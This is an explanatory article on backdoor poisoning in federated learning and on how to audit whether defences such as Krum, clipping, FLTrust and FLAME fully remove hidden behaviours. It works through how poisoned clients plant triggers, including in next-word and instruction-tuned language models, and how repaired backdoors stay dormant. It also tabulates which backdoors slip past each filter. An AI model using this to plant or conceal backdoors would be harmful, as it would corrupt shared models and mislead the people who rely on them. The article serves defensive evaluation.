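# Auditing whether defences against backdoor poisoning in federated learning fully remove hidden behaviours

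## Federated learning and the hidden behaviours that poisoned clients can plant

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. The server combines these changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is excellent training data, but much of it is too private to upload.

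The server therefore never inspects the training data and cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a few clients can have them train on falsified examples to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers have built many defences against backdoors, and they usually report success when the trigger stops working. Judging these reports requires knowing how the behaviour gets into the model and what may remain of it after the trigger fails.

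### One round of training

At the start of round *t* the server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$. Client *k* trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, and arrives at its own version of the weights. The difference between that version and $w_t$ is the client's update, $\Delta_k$. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a formula for combining the updates. The rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which gives each client a say in proportion to its data:

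$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. The server sends the new weights to a newly selected set of clients, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

Much of the work on backdoors uses a simpler version that gives each of the *m* selected clients equal weight, 1/*m*. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences in federated learning, explains that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. Many servers also multiply the combined update by a server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round.

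### Backdoor, trigger and target

The problem goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which describes attacks on two models. The first classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ten of its 100 clients took part in each training round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with racing stripes as birds and classify everything else correctly. The second model predicted the next word in a sentence and was trained on posts from 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as one client. The attacker wanted it to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

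The stripes and the opening words are the triggers. The target is the output that the attacker wants, "bird" or "delicious", together with the rule for which inputs should produce it. In the first example the rule covers only cars, which is easy to overlook, and a tester who pasted racing stripes onto photographs of ships would be testing a behaviour that the attacker never trained.

Nobody has to tamper with an input to trigger either of these backdoors, because the striped car can simply drive past the camera and the user can type the sentence unprompted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call such backdoors semantic. They also planted the older kind, in which the trigger is a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. The attacker can add this pattern to any photograph and wants the model to answer "bird" whatever the image shows.

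Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a critical review of backdoors that several clients plant together, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\,[\,f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\,]$$

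where *f* is the model, *x* an input with true label *y*, *g* the trigger and *y\** the target label. The condition after the bar leaves out inputs that belong to the target class already, since a model that recognises real birds would otherwise earn a score above zero without having any backdoor.

An ASR also depends on the images used to measure it. For each of their semantic image backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three photographs from the attacker's training and tested on 1,000 random rotations and crops of them. A rate near 100 per cent on such a set shows that the backdoor works, but is weak evidence of how widely it generalises to other striped cars.

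### Why averaging weakens a backdoor and repetition restores it

Take a single weight that stands at 0, and suppose that the backdoor needs it at 1. Ten clients take part, each counting equally. Nine honest clients propose no change and the poisoned one proposes +1, so FedAvg moves the weight by

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0}{10} = 0.1$$

The weight is now 0.1, a tenth of the value the poisoned client proposed. In the next round it joins, the client proposes adding the missing 0.9. A tenth of that survives, so the weight rises to 0.19. After the client has taken part in ten rounds, the weight is 0.65, and after 22 it is 0.90.

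However, honest clients' training will usually change the weight too. If each one's training moves it 5 per cent of the way back towards zero, the weight levels off near 0.69 for as long as the poisoned client keeps taking part. Once that client is gone, the weight halves in about 14 rounds. These figures are only an illustration. A real backdoor involves many weights, and a network's output does not change in proportion to any one of them, so a tenth of the proposed change need not produce a tenth of the ASR.

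The experiments follow the same pattern. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one client train on mislabelled images and join a single round with an update of ordinary size, the backdoor did not take hold. Dao and colleagues let an attacker control 10 per cent of the clients for 300 rounds in which the server chose participants at random. With plain FedAvg and a fixed pixel patch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 58.2 per cent over the last 30 rounds, then stayed above 50 per cent through 263 rounds of honest training. On a set of handwritten characters, the same kind of attack reached 65.2 per cent but fell below 50 per cent after 48 rounds of honest training.

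Poisoned contributions accumulate whether they come from one client or several. Lian and colleagues compared four attackers who each contributed once with one attacker who contributed four times. All of them sent enlarged updates. After 100 honest rounds, the single attacker's attack success rate (ASR) was within 6.1 percentage points of the group's.

A malicious client can exceed the one-tenth in the example by enlarging its update. FedAvg sets no limit on the size of an update, so a client can send one large enough to make up for the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with one client and brought backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent in one round. Several defences cap the size of updates for this reason.

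How fast a backdoor fades depends as much on the training as on the attack. Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate made the model learn the backdoor sooner and also lose it sooner once the attack stopped. In the word-prediction task, backdoors on common phrases such as "like driving" faded faster than those on unusual ones, probably because honest users also write the common phrases and their updates overwrite the association. An attack success rate measured mid-attack therefore measures something different from one taken a hundred rounds later, which may be low even if the defence had no effect.

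Language models much larger than the next-word predictor of 2018 are also vulnerable to backdoors. *ProtegoFed* (2026) deals with federated instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow requests. In its experiments, backdoor behaviour began to appear when about 2 per cent of the samples across all clients were poisoned, and it was pronounced at around 10 per cent.

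### Why clean accuracy stays high and honest clients look strange

An attacker wants the model to keep performing well on its main task, because a model that performs badly is unlikely to be deployed. Poisoned clients therefore train on correctly labelled examples as well as backdoored ones. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, each batch of 64 contained 20 images with the semantic backdoor, and the rest were normal.

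Clean accuracy is an average over inputs that rarely or never contain the trigger. CIFAR-10 contains 21 photographs of cars with racing stripes among tens of thousands of images. A model that called every one of them a bird would lose less than a twentieth of a percentage point, far less than the normal variation between rounds. A backdoor triggered by a pixel patch that never occurs in the test set doesn't lower measured accuracy. In the word predictor, the forced output doesn't look like a mistake, because "delicious" is a reasonable thing to say about pasta and ordinary next-word accuracy was only about 20 per cent before the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten sentence backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90 per cent of the time right after the attack, while accuracy on ordinary text dropped by less than 1 per cent.

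If the finished model looks normal, the server can still look for poisoned updates as they arrive, but these are hard to tell from honest ones when the clients' data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning here that its distribution differs from client to client. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) names three such differences. Clients may hold different labels, as when one phone has photographs of dogs and another of food. The same label may look different from client to client, as handwriting does. Some clients may also hold far more data than others. Each of these differences pushes honest updates apart, so a person who writes in an uncommon dialect can send an update at least as far from the average as a poisoned one.

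A server that treats unusual updates as malicious will then penalise honest clients. In one test in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which presents a filter named FedMAST, the server rejected five recurring honest clients 82.98 per cent of the time, compared with 19.00 per cent for honest clients otherwise. Clean accuracy fell only from 95.74 to 95.26 per cent, so no one could have inferred from accuracy alone that the training had lost nearly all of those five clients' data. The loss of accuracy was larger when Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with a median in place of the average. With no attacker present, it was 16.2 per cent accurate instead of 19.3.

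Unusual data is also the reason to use federated learning. A server that accepts only updates close to the average loses much of what the clients' private data could have added.

### Where a defence can act, and what it can leave behind

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by when they act. Before aggregation, the server can examine the updates and discard or shrink suspicious ones. During aggregation, it can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of clients (robust aggregation). After aggregation, it can repair the model, for instance by removing some neurons or training it further. Dao and colleagues add a few defences that run on the clients. The distinction between filtering updates and robust aggregation is loose, and the same method can be classed as either.

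What a defence needs depends on where it is applied. Filtering requires access to individual updates, which the server loses under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by revealing only the sum of their updates. Repair does not need individual updates but generally needs some clean data. *Defending the Edge* (2025) points out that a server in a privacy-sensitive setting may not have any.

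A defence's position also affects what can remain in the model, as the single weight from the earlier example shows. If a filter catches every poisoned update, the weight stays at 0 and the model never learns the backdoor. If the filter catches only most of them, or a cap reduces their size, the weight might reach 0.2, and the model learns a weakened backdoor that works on some triggered inputs but fails on most. In a third case, the weight climbs to 0.65 and stays there, but a repair after training adjusts a second weight that cancels its effect on the output. The backdoor is then inactive, although the model still contains what it learned. If the backdoor in the second case is weak enough, the ASR could be close to zero in all three.

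The third case has been observed in experiments. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained models that various repair methods had brought down to a low attack success rate (ASR), using a small dataset that included a few triggered examples. The backdoor came back within a few passes, while the ASR stayed low in models that had never contained the backdoor and were given the same training. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined the internals of repaired models and concluded that the backdoors "lie dormant rather than being eliminated". Both groups used models from ordinary centralised training, so their figures may not carry over to federated models.

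The distinction between a backdoor that is absent and one that is only cancelled out may matter more in federated learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that a federated model often continues training after deployment, using updates from unvetted clients. A few of these updates might be enough to undo the cancellation, whereas a model that never learned the backdoor would have to learn it from scratch. An ASR measured on the day of the repair would not reveal this risk.

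## Deciding what "fully removed" means before testing

Because a backdoor can remain after its trigger stops working, an auditor can split "removed" into four claims, each needing its own evidence.

- Claim 1: the known trigger works no more often than it does on a clean reference model, meaning a model trained in the same way but with no poisoned clients.
- Claim 2: the same holds for variants and parts of the trigger, for other targets, and after further honest training.
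- Claim 3: the model relearns the backdoor no faster than a clean reference model does, and its internal responses to triggered inputs are no closer to those of the backdoored model.
- Claim 4: no trigger in a stated class works, including triggers that nobody has disclosed.

For a trigger *g* and target *y\**, Claim 1 amounts to

$$\mathrm{ASR}_D(g, y^*) - \mathrm{ASR}_C(g, y^*) \le \delta$$

where *D* is the defended model, *C* the clean reference model and δ a small margin that the auditor chooses before testing. The second term is the background rate. It is rarely zero, because any classifier makes mistakes and some of them land on the target class. Claim 2 requires the same inequality for every trigger and target on a list, and again after more rounds of honest training.

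Claim 4 replaces the list with a class, such as every square patch that covers at most 2 per cent of an image. The class has to be stated because nobody can test all possible triggers, and cryptographers have shown that some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

### Why one claim does not establish the next

Suppose four poisoned clients each train on one piece of a four-piece patch. A defence might stop the whole patch from working (Claim 1) but leave a single piece that still works, which would refute Claim 2. The risk is realistic because one piece alone reached an ASR of 80 per cent in 19 of the 60 models that Lian and colleagues trained this way without a defence. They also reviewed 15 papers that used split triggers to test attacks or defences, and every one measured only the whole trigger. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* does the same. When Lian and colleagues repaired some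 of their models, they found none that stopped responding to the whole trigger but still responded strongly to a single piece. However, Zhu and colleagues found slightly altered triggers that still worked on repaired models when the originals did not.

The target can change too. If a trigger used to make the model label cars as birds and now makes it label them as frogs, the ASR for "bird" is zero, but the trigger still controls the output. Reporting the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly can reveal this. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports this share as the robustness rate. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies a setting in which the parties hold different features of the same records. It recommends checking each target class separately,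 since an average can hide the one that a defence fails to protect.

Further honest training usually weakens a backdoor, but not always. Lian and colleagues trained one group of poisoned models for five extra passes over 100 clean images, and the average attack success rate rose from 75.4 to 80.4 per cent.

A model can also satisfy Claim 2 and fail Claim 3, if a repair has only cancelled the backdoor's effect on the output. Min and colleagues come close to showing this with their retraining experiment, the retuning test. For a trigger made of faint noise spread over the image, one repair method brought the ASR to 0.81 per cent, slightly below the clean model's 0.90. After retuning on data with a single triggered image, the repaired model's ASR was 99.87 per cent and the clean model's was 8.12. Strictly, this shows a model that satisfies Claim 1 and fails Claim 3, because they did not first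 test variants of the trigger. But testing variants only adds more queries, and none of them will reveal a backdoor whose effect on the output is fully cancelled.

Claim 3 concerns one known backdoor, so it does not establish Claim 4. If two attackers took part and the defence rejected every update from the first, the model would have to learn the first attacker's backdoor from scratch, as a clean model would. The second attacker's backdoor could still be fully active.

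Claim 4 does not establish Claim 3 either, because a search for working triggers will not find a dormant backdoor. A model that nobody poisoned can also fail Claim 4. Min and colleagues found that input changes optimised to revive a backdoor in repaired models could also fool a clean one, until they added a penalty against this. A trigger that an auditor finds by searching is therefore a weakness in the model, but not by itself proof of poisoning.

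### The three models to compare

A low ASR can have causes unrelated to any defence. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) studied federated intrusion detection, in which organisations jointly train a model to recognise malicious network traffic. Their attacker wanted the model to label such traffic harmless. On one dataset, the undefended poisoned model had an ASR of only 33 per cent, while every defended model had one close to 100 per cent. Tusar and Sazid attribute the lower figure to the undefended model's poorer classification rather than greater robustness. A defence that damages accuracy could produce a low ASR in the same way.

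An audit compares the defended model with two others. The clean reference model supplies the background rate. The undefended model, trained with the same poisoned clients, shows whether there was a backdoor to remove, since poisoning doesn't always produce one. In 17 of the 60 split-trigger models that Lian and colleagues trained, the whole trigger never reached 80 per cent success, and on one handwritten-digit network this happened in seven of ten runs. A defence tested only on such runs would get credit for removing backdoors that had barely formed.

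All three models should share the same data split (which client holds which examples), sequence of selected clients and seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). With random client selection, the digit network's ASR averaged 36.0 per cent over five seeds with a standard deviation of 49.2, because the attack tended either to succeed almost completely or to fail. If the attack succeeded on the undefended run's seed but failed on a different seed used for the defended run, the defence would appear to have removed nearly all of the hidden behaviour.

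Lian and colleagues avoided this by keeping clients, data and sampling identical across the runs they compared. The runs still diverge once a defence rejects its first update, because honest clients then train from different weights, but that divergence is part of the defence's effect. In the clean reference model, the clients that would have been poisoned should train honestly, or the model will lack their data as well as the poison. The study by Lian and colleagues is weaker here because they trained the clean model only once per configuration, with randomly selected clients, so it is a general reference rather than a matched comparison for each poisoned run.

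Sometimes an auditor cannot build all three. Training the clean reference model is often impractical for a live system, because the data is on clients' devices and thousands of them would have to train again. Without it, a very high ASR would still be strong evidence against Claim 1, but 3 per cent might be either the background rate or a weak backdoor. The auditor can roughly estimate the background rate by counting how often the defended model assigns the same inputs to the target without the trigger. If the trigger is known, the auditor can also replace the clean model with a poisoned model further trained on triggered images with their correct labels, as Min and colleagues did in one experiment. In their retuning test this substitute behaved much like a clean model, with an ASR of 4.93 per cent on the noise trigger against the clean model's 8.12. However, its reliability as a reference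 depends on how thoroughly the further training removed the backdoor.

Without the undefended poisoned model, an auditor can still test whether the trigger works, but cannot attribute a failed trigger to the defence. The auditor also cannot compute the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), because it places the defended model's internal responses on a scale between the clean model's and the backdoored model's. The retuning test is still possible because it compares the defended model only with the clean one.

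### Auditing a defence or auditing a model

In a simulation, the auditor plants the backdoor and therefore knows the trigger, the target and the poisoned clients. The auditor can also train all three models as often as the budget allows. The result is evidence about the defence, but only under the conditions tried. Tusar and Sazid varied the strength of their trigger while holding everything else fixed. At a strength of 0.5, their own defence, RepGuard, held the ASR to 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for plain FedAvg. At a strength of 2 or more, the ASR was close to 100 per cent with or without RepGuard.

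The defence must also not use information that only the auditor has. RepGuard scores each client partly by how similarly its model represents clean data that the server holds. In one set of runs, this gave an ASR of 49 per cent. The ASR fell to 12 per cent when Tusar and Sazid also let the server test each client's model on the attacker's trigger. A real server wouldn't have that trigger, so only the 49 per cent figure is relevant to deployment.

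A deployed model has one training history, which nobody can rerun under other conditions. It may contain no backdoor, or one whose trigger only the attacker knows. Auditors can then test Claims 1 to 3 only for triggers that someone already suspects, so only Claim 4 covers unsuspected ones. Success in a simulated audit doesn't imply success in an audit of a deployed model, or vice versa. A defence that did well in simulation may have faced a different trigger in deployment, and a deployed model may pass because nobody attacked it.

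The table lists what the auditor needs to test each claim on the defended model. Testing claims 1 to 3 also requires the clean reference model.

| Claim | Queries | Weights | Client updates | Trigger | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known trigger | Yes | No | No | Yes | The ASR exceeds the background rate by more than the margin |
| 2. Variants, other targets, later rounds | Yes | For further training | For further training | Yes, with its parts and variants | Any trigger and target on the list exceeds the margin, immediately or after more honest rounds |
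| 3. Nothing dormant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The ASR rises faster in retuning than on the clean reference model, or the BEC is clearly above 0 |
| 4. No trigger in a stated class | Yes | For most searches | No | No | A search finds a trigger in the class that also works on fresh inputs |

Auditors need client updates only to continue the training, but the updates also help to explain a result. Lian and colleagues tested FLTrust, a defence that weights each update by how well it agrees with one the server computes on its own clean data. On CIFAR-10, the logs showed that FLTrust had admitted 58 per cent of the poisoned updates, although the ASR of a split trigger ended at 6.6 per cent. From the ASR alone, an auditor might have concluded that FLTrust had rejected nearly all of them.

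### What to fix in advance

Several choices can turn a failed audit into a pass, so the auditor should write them down before seeing any results.

The ASR depends partly on the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues found that going from one attacker to four, with no defence, raised it by between 7.5 and 64.6 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, network and schedule. Published tests differ widely in the share of clients that are malicious. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, makes 15 per cent of clients malicious. *Alignment Checking* uses 30 per cent by default and has all 20 clients train in every round.

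The share of malicious clients does not determine how often they take part. Lian and colleagues tested two schedules with four attackers among 100 clients. In one, the server picked ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds. In the other, all four attackers joined every round for 20 rounds. Both schedules produce about 80 poisoned updates, yet after 100 further rounds without attackers on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate of the whole trigger was 53.2 per cent under the first and 32.0 per cent under the second. Eight of the 15 papers they reviewed did not report whether attackers were forced into rounds or sampled. An audit should set the schedule beforehand and log the actual number of poisoned updates in each run.

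The tolerated loss of accuracy matters because a server can suppress almost any backdoor by damaging the model enough. Lian and colleagues allowed a loss of one percentage point when choosing how much random noise to add to the updates on CIFAR-10. In their first version of the experiment, even the smallest noise level they tried lowered accuracy by 19.9 points on one network and 35.9 on another, partly because the code mishandled some of the model's internal statistics. After correcting the code, they found a noise level that lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. At that level the whole trigger still worked 71.5 per cent of the time, so this defence did not remove the backdoor within the accuracy loss they had allowed.

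Pass thresholds need the same treatment, and the published ones vary in what they establish:

- For Claim 1, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, offers a usable rule. It finds no clear evidence of a backdoor if the average ASR is at or below that of an unpoisoned model plus one standard deviation. The weakness is that noisy measurements widen the margin and make the test easier to pass.
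- For single pieces of a trigger, Lian and colleagues counted a repair as having missed one if the whole trigger fell below 20 per cent while a piece stayed at 50 or more. No model met that condition. In one group of repaired models, however, the best single piece averaged 23.3 per cent and the whole trigger 19.0. A rule that required both to be near the background rate would have failed that group.
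- For persistence, *BackDFL* counts the rounds until the ASR drops below a set level, such as 50 per cent. That is useful for comparing how long backdoors last, but a backdoor that works 49 per cent of the time has not gone.

The number of seeds also belongs on the list of things to decide before testing. Tusar and Sazid began with three seeds, and on one dataset their defence seemed to have a large, statistically significant advantage over FLTrust. With six seeds, the advantage was no longer significant. If they had been free to stop whenever the results looked good, they could have published the three-seed result.

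Lian and colleagues show how to make such commitments checkable. They chose settings using a separate seed and stored them in a file with a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose later edits, then ran the five seeds they reported. They labelled 365 runs added afterwards as exploratory. However, they had chosen how long the attackers train using only the whole trigger, which was unfair to the split trigger. On small networks, the split trigger trailed by up to 56.1 points, but the gap disappeared when they tuned both the same way. An auditor who tunes the attack on one model and reuses the settings on another can mistake a badly tuned attack for a good defence.

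## How defences that filter or limit client updates work

A server that filters updates receives one long list of numbers from each client and has no access to the trigger. It can check only how large the numbers are, which direction they move the model and how they compare with other clients' numbers. The trigger and target affect filtering only through those numbers, so a filter can stop one backdoor and miss another.

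### Rules that discount outliers

Plain averaging offers no protection against a client that ignores the protocol. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server adds up updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector at all. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

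Their alternative, Krum, keeps only one update per round, the one with the closest neighbours. Suppose *m* clients take part and the server assumes that at most *f* of them are malicious. For each client *k*, the server finds the *m − f − 2* updates nearest to $\Delta_k$, a set called $N(k)$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(k) = \sum_{j \in N(k)} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Krum uses the update with the lowest score as the round's result. The proof that this works requires 2*f* + 2 < *m*, so with 20 clients it covers at most eight malicious ones. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which non-IID data violates. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards less of the honest clients' training.

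Other rules treat each weight separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes a fraction β from each end and averages the set $U_i$ that remains for weight *i*:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U_i} x$$

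Both rules respond to extreme values on individual weights, so they can miss an update that moves millions of weights slightly in a harmful direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that under weak assumptions about the honest updates, the worst-case error of both rules exceeds the best achievable by a factor of the square root of the number of weights. For an image network with 11 million weights, that factor is about 3,300. The guarantee is therefore weak for large models, although real errors may be far smaller.

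The geometric median treats each update as one point in space and looks for the location *z* with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the client's share of the total weight. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update pulls *z* no harder than a near one. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduced RFA, a defence based on this rule. The server approximates *z* by repeated averaging, each time weighting a client by $\alpha_k$ divided by its distance from the previous estimate. *FedSECA* (2024) used three repetitions in its experiments. RFA tolerates corruption of up to half the total weight and does not require an estimate of *f*, although Pillutla and colleagues proved convergence only for clients with identically distributed data.

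Norm clipping limits the size of each update to a bound *S* and leaves its direction alone:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

After clipping, the server often adds random noise to blur what remains. Two papers found that these defences only partly removed backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limited the attacks then known on a set of handwritten characters, and that a little noise helped further. The results in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) were more mixed. Clipping with noise reduced the attack success rate to 16 per cent on handwritten characters but only to about 35 per cent on sentiment classification of short posts. On next-word prediction, clipping alone left three backdoors working 60 to 70 per cent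 of the time.

### Ten clients and one weight

This example again uses a single weight that starts at 0, and the backdoor needs it to be 1. Nine honest clients propose changes of −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average to zero. The tenth client is malicious and proposes either 5 or 0.3. The table shows how much the weight changes in each case.

| Rule | Malicious client proposes 5 | Malicious client proposes 0.3 |
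|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed from each end | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clipping at 0.5, then averaging | 0.05 | 0.03 |

When the client proposes 5, all three defences remove nine-tenths of the damage. Clipping reduces the 5 to 0.5. The trimmed mean discards the 5 along with an honest −0.4, and losing that honest value causes the remaining shift.

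When the malicious client proposes 0.3, clipping leaves the value unchanged. The trimmed mean discards −0.4 and 0.4, which both come from honest clients, and keeps the malicious value. That value is now averaged with seven others instead of nine, so the trimmed mean moves the weight further than plain averaging does. If this happens every round and the honest updates continue to cancel out, the weight passes 1 after 27 rounds.

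An honest client also proposed 0.3, and nothing in the ten numbers tells the two apart. A cleverer formula would not solve this. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure the robustness of an aggregation rule *F* by its largest possible error relative to the spread of the honest updates:

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F - \bar{\Delta}_H \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \lVert \Delta_k - \bar{\Delta}_H \rVert^2}$$

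*H* is the set of honest clients, $\bar{\Delta}_H$ is their average update, and the supremum (the least upper bound) is taken over all possible updates and all choices of *H*. For ten clients, one of them malicious, the paper's bounds place Krum's score between 0.8 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it keeps nine updates. This was the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The paper also shows that no rule can score below *f*/(*m* − 2*f*), which is 0.125 here. The square root of 0.125 is about 0.35, so the worst-case error is at least 0.35 times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average.

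The error therefore scales with the disagreement among honest clients. If their values ran from −0.8 to 0.8, a malicious 0.6 would pass as easily as 0.3 does above. Recruiting more clients doesn't help if the malicious fraction α stays the same. Yin and colleagues show that for a standard class of learning problems, no algorithm can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k m}}$$

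where each client holds $n_k$ examples. More clients shrink the second term but not the first.

### Rules that compare directions and behaviour

FoolsGold starts from the opposite premise to Krum. Honest clients have different data and should send different updates, whereas malicious clients who share a goal should send similar ones. The server adds up each client's past updates into a history $H_k$ and measures the cosine similarity between histories, which is 1 when two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A client's weight starts from

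$$1 - \max_{j \neq k} \cos(H_k, H_j)$$

and the server then rescales the weights so that near-duplicates count for almost nothing. This can catch a group planting one trigger and target together. A lone malicious client has no near-duplicate, so FoolsGold has no reason to reduce its weight.

FLTrust needs a small clean dataset on the server. In every round the server trains on it and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$, then gives each client a trust score:

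$$\tau_k = \max\left(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\right)$$

It rescales all client updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by their scores. A client whose update points against the server's own update gets a score of zero, but one that mostly learns the normal task and also learns a backdoor may score well.

The robust learning rate is a vote on the direction in which each weight should move. For weight *i*, the server counts the signs of the clients' values and sets the learning rate to

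$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \geq \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When too few clients agree on which way a weight should move, the defence moves it in the opposite direction to the average update. In the example with a malicious 0.3, five clients vote up, four vote down and one abstains. The net vote of 1 is below the threshold θ of 4, so the weight moves by −0.03 instead of +0.03. The defence also reverses honest learning on weights where honest clients disagree.

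*FLAME* (2021) combines three steps. The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which measures how much their directions differ. It groups the updates using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out outliers, and keeps only the largest group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median size in that round. Finally, it adds noise proportional to the clipping bound to every weight, whether or not anything is suspicious.

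DeepSight tries to infer what each client trained on. It examines how each client changed the network's last layer and what the client's model outputs on random inputs, groups clients whose data seem alike, and discards groups that appear to have trained on unusually few labels. It then clips the remaining updates.

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) presents MESAS, a defence that filters clients using six measurements. Two are the Euclidean and cosine distances between a client's model and the previous global model. The others are the number of weights that increased, the variance of the weights, and the largest and smallest changes to any weight. For each measurement, the server uses statistical tests to check whether the clients' values lie evenly around the median. If they don't, it splits the values into two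 clusters and removes the clients in the smaller one. It repeats this until the values pass the tests.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, object to all such statistics because a malicious client trains on the normal task as well as the backdoor, which makes its update resemble an honest one. The differences shrink further as the model converges. Their filter, MASA, makes each client's model unlearn clean data. A backdoored model should lose its normal ability faster than an honest one, because the weights that serve the backdoor do little on clean inputs. This happened in a small test with two malicious clients out of six.

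*Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024) also judges clients by how their models behave. The server trains its own model on clean data and measures, for each class, how far that model's outputs move from those of the previous global model. On CIFAR-10, it rejects any client whose largest shift is at least about twice the server model's. A backdoored client's shift tends to be most visible for the target class.

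### Which backdoors produce a signal

The entries below follow from how the rules work. They are expectations for an auditor to test, not measured results.

| Rule | Backdoor that should produce a signal | Backdoor that need not |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum, RFA | One that requires a large change to the whole model | A small patch learned alongside the normal task |
| Median, trimmed mean | One that depends on large changes to a few weights | One spread thinly over many weights |
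| Clipping | Any trigger planted in one or two rounds by enlarged updates | Any trigger planted gradually |
| FoolsGold | One trigger and target shared by several clients | A backdoor from a single client |
| FLTrust | A target that contradicts the server's clean examples, such as common cars labelled birds | A rare trigger absent from the server's data |
| Robust learning rate | A trigger that needs weights honest clients disagree about or leave alone | A target that honest data already favours, such as a plausible next word |
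| FLAME | One that turns the whole update away from a tight honest group | One whose effect on direction is smaller than honest variation |
| DeepSight | Many kinds of input sent to one target | A narrow target rule, such as striped cars only |
| MESAS | One that makes any of the six measurements unusual | One that leaves all six within the honest range |

An experiment by Krauß and Dmitrienko shows how badly a filter can fail when its signal is missing. Honest clients trained a CIFAR-10 model for 50 rounds. In the next round, nine of 20 clients were malicious and used a pixel patch as the trigger. The table gives the ASR in per cent after that round, first with similar data on every client, then with data that differed both within and between clients.

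| Aggregation | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, honest clients only | 1.85 | 12.71 |
| FedAvg, malicious clients only | 83.00 | 88.96 |
| FedAvg, all clients | 42.94 | 77.37 |
| Krum | 83.53 | 89.07 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.05 | 89.55 |
| FLAME | 79.17 | 79.17 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.13 | 76.36 |
| Median | 44.60 | 52.75 |
| Clipping | 42.81 | 75.60 |
| FLTrust | 23.08 | 81.61 |
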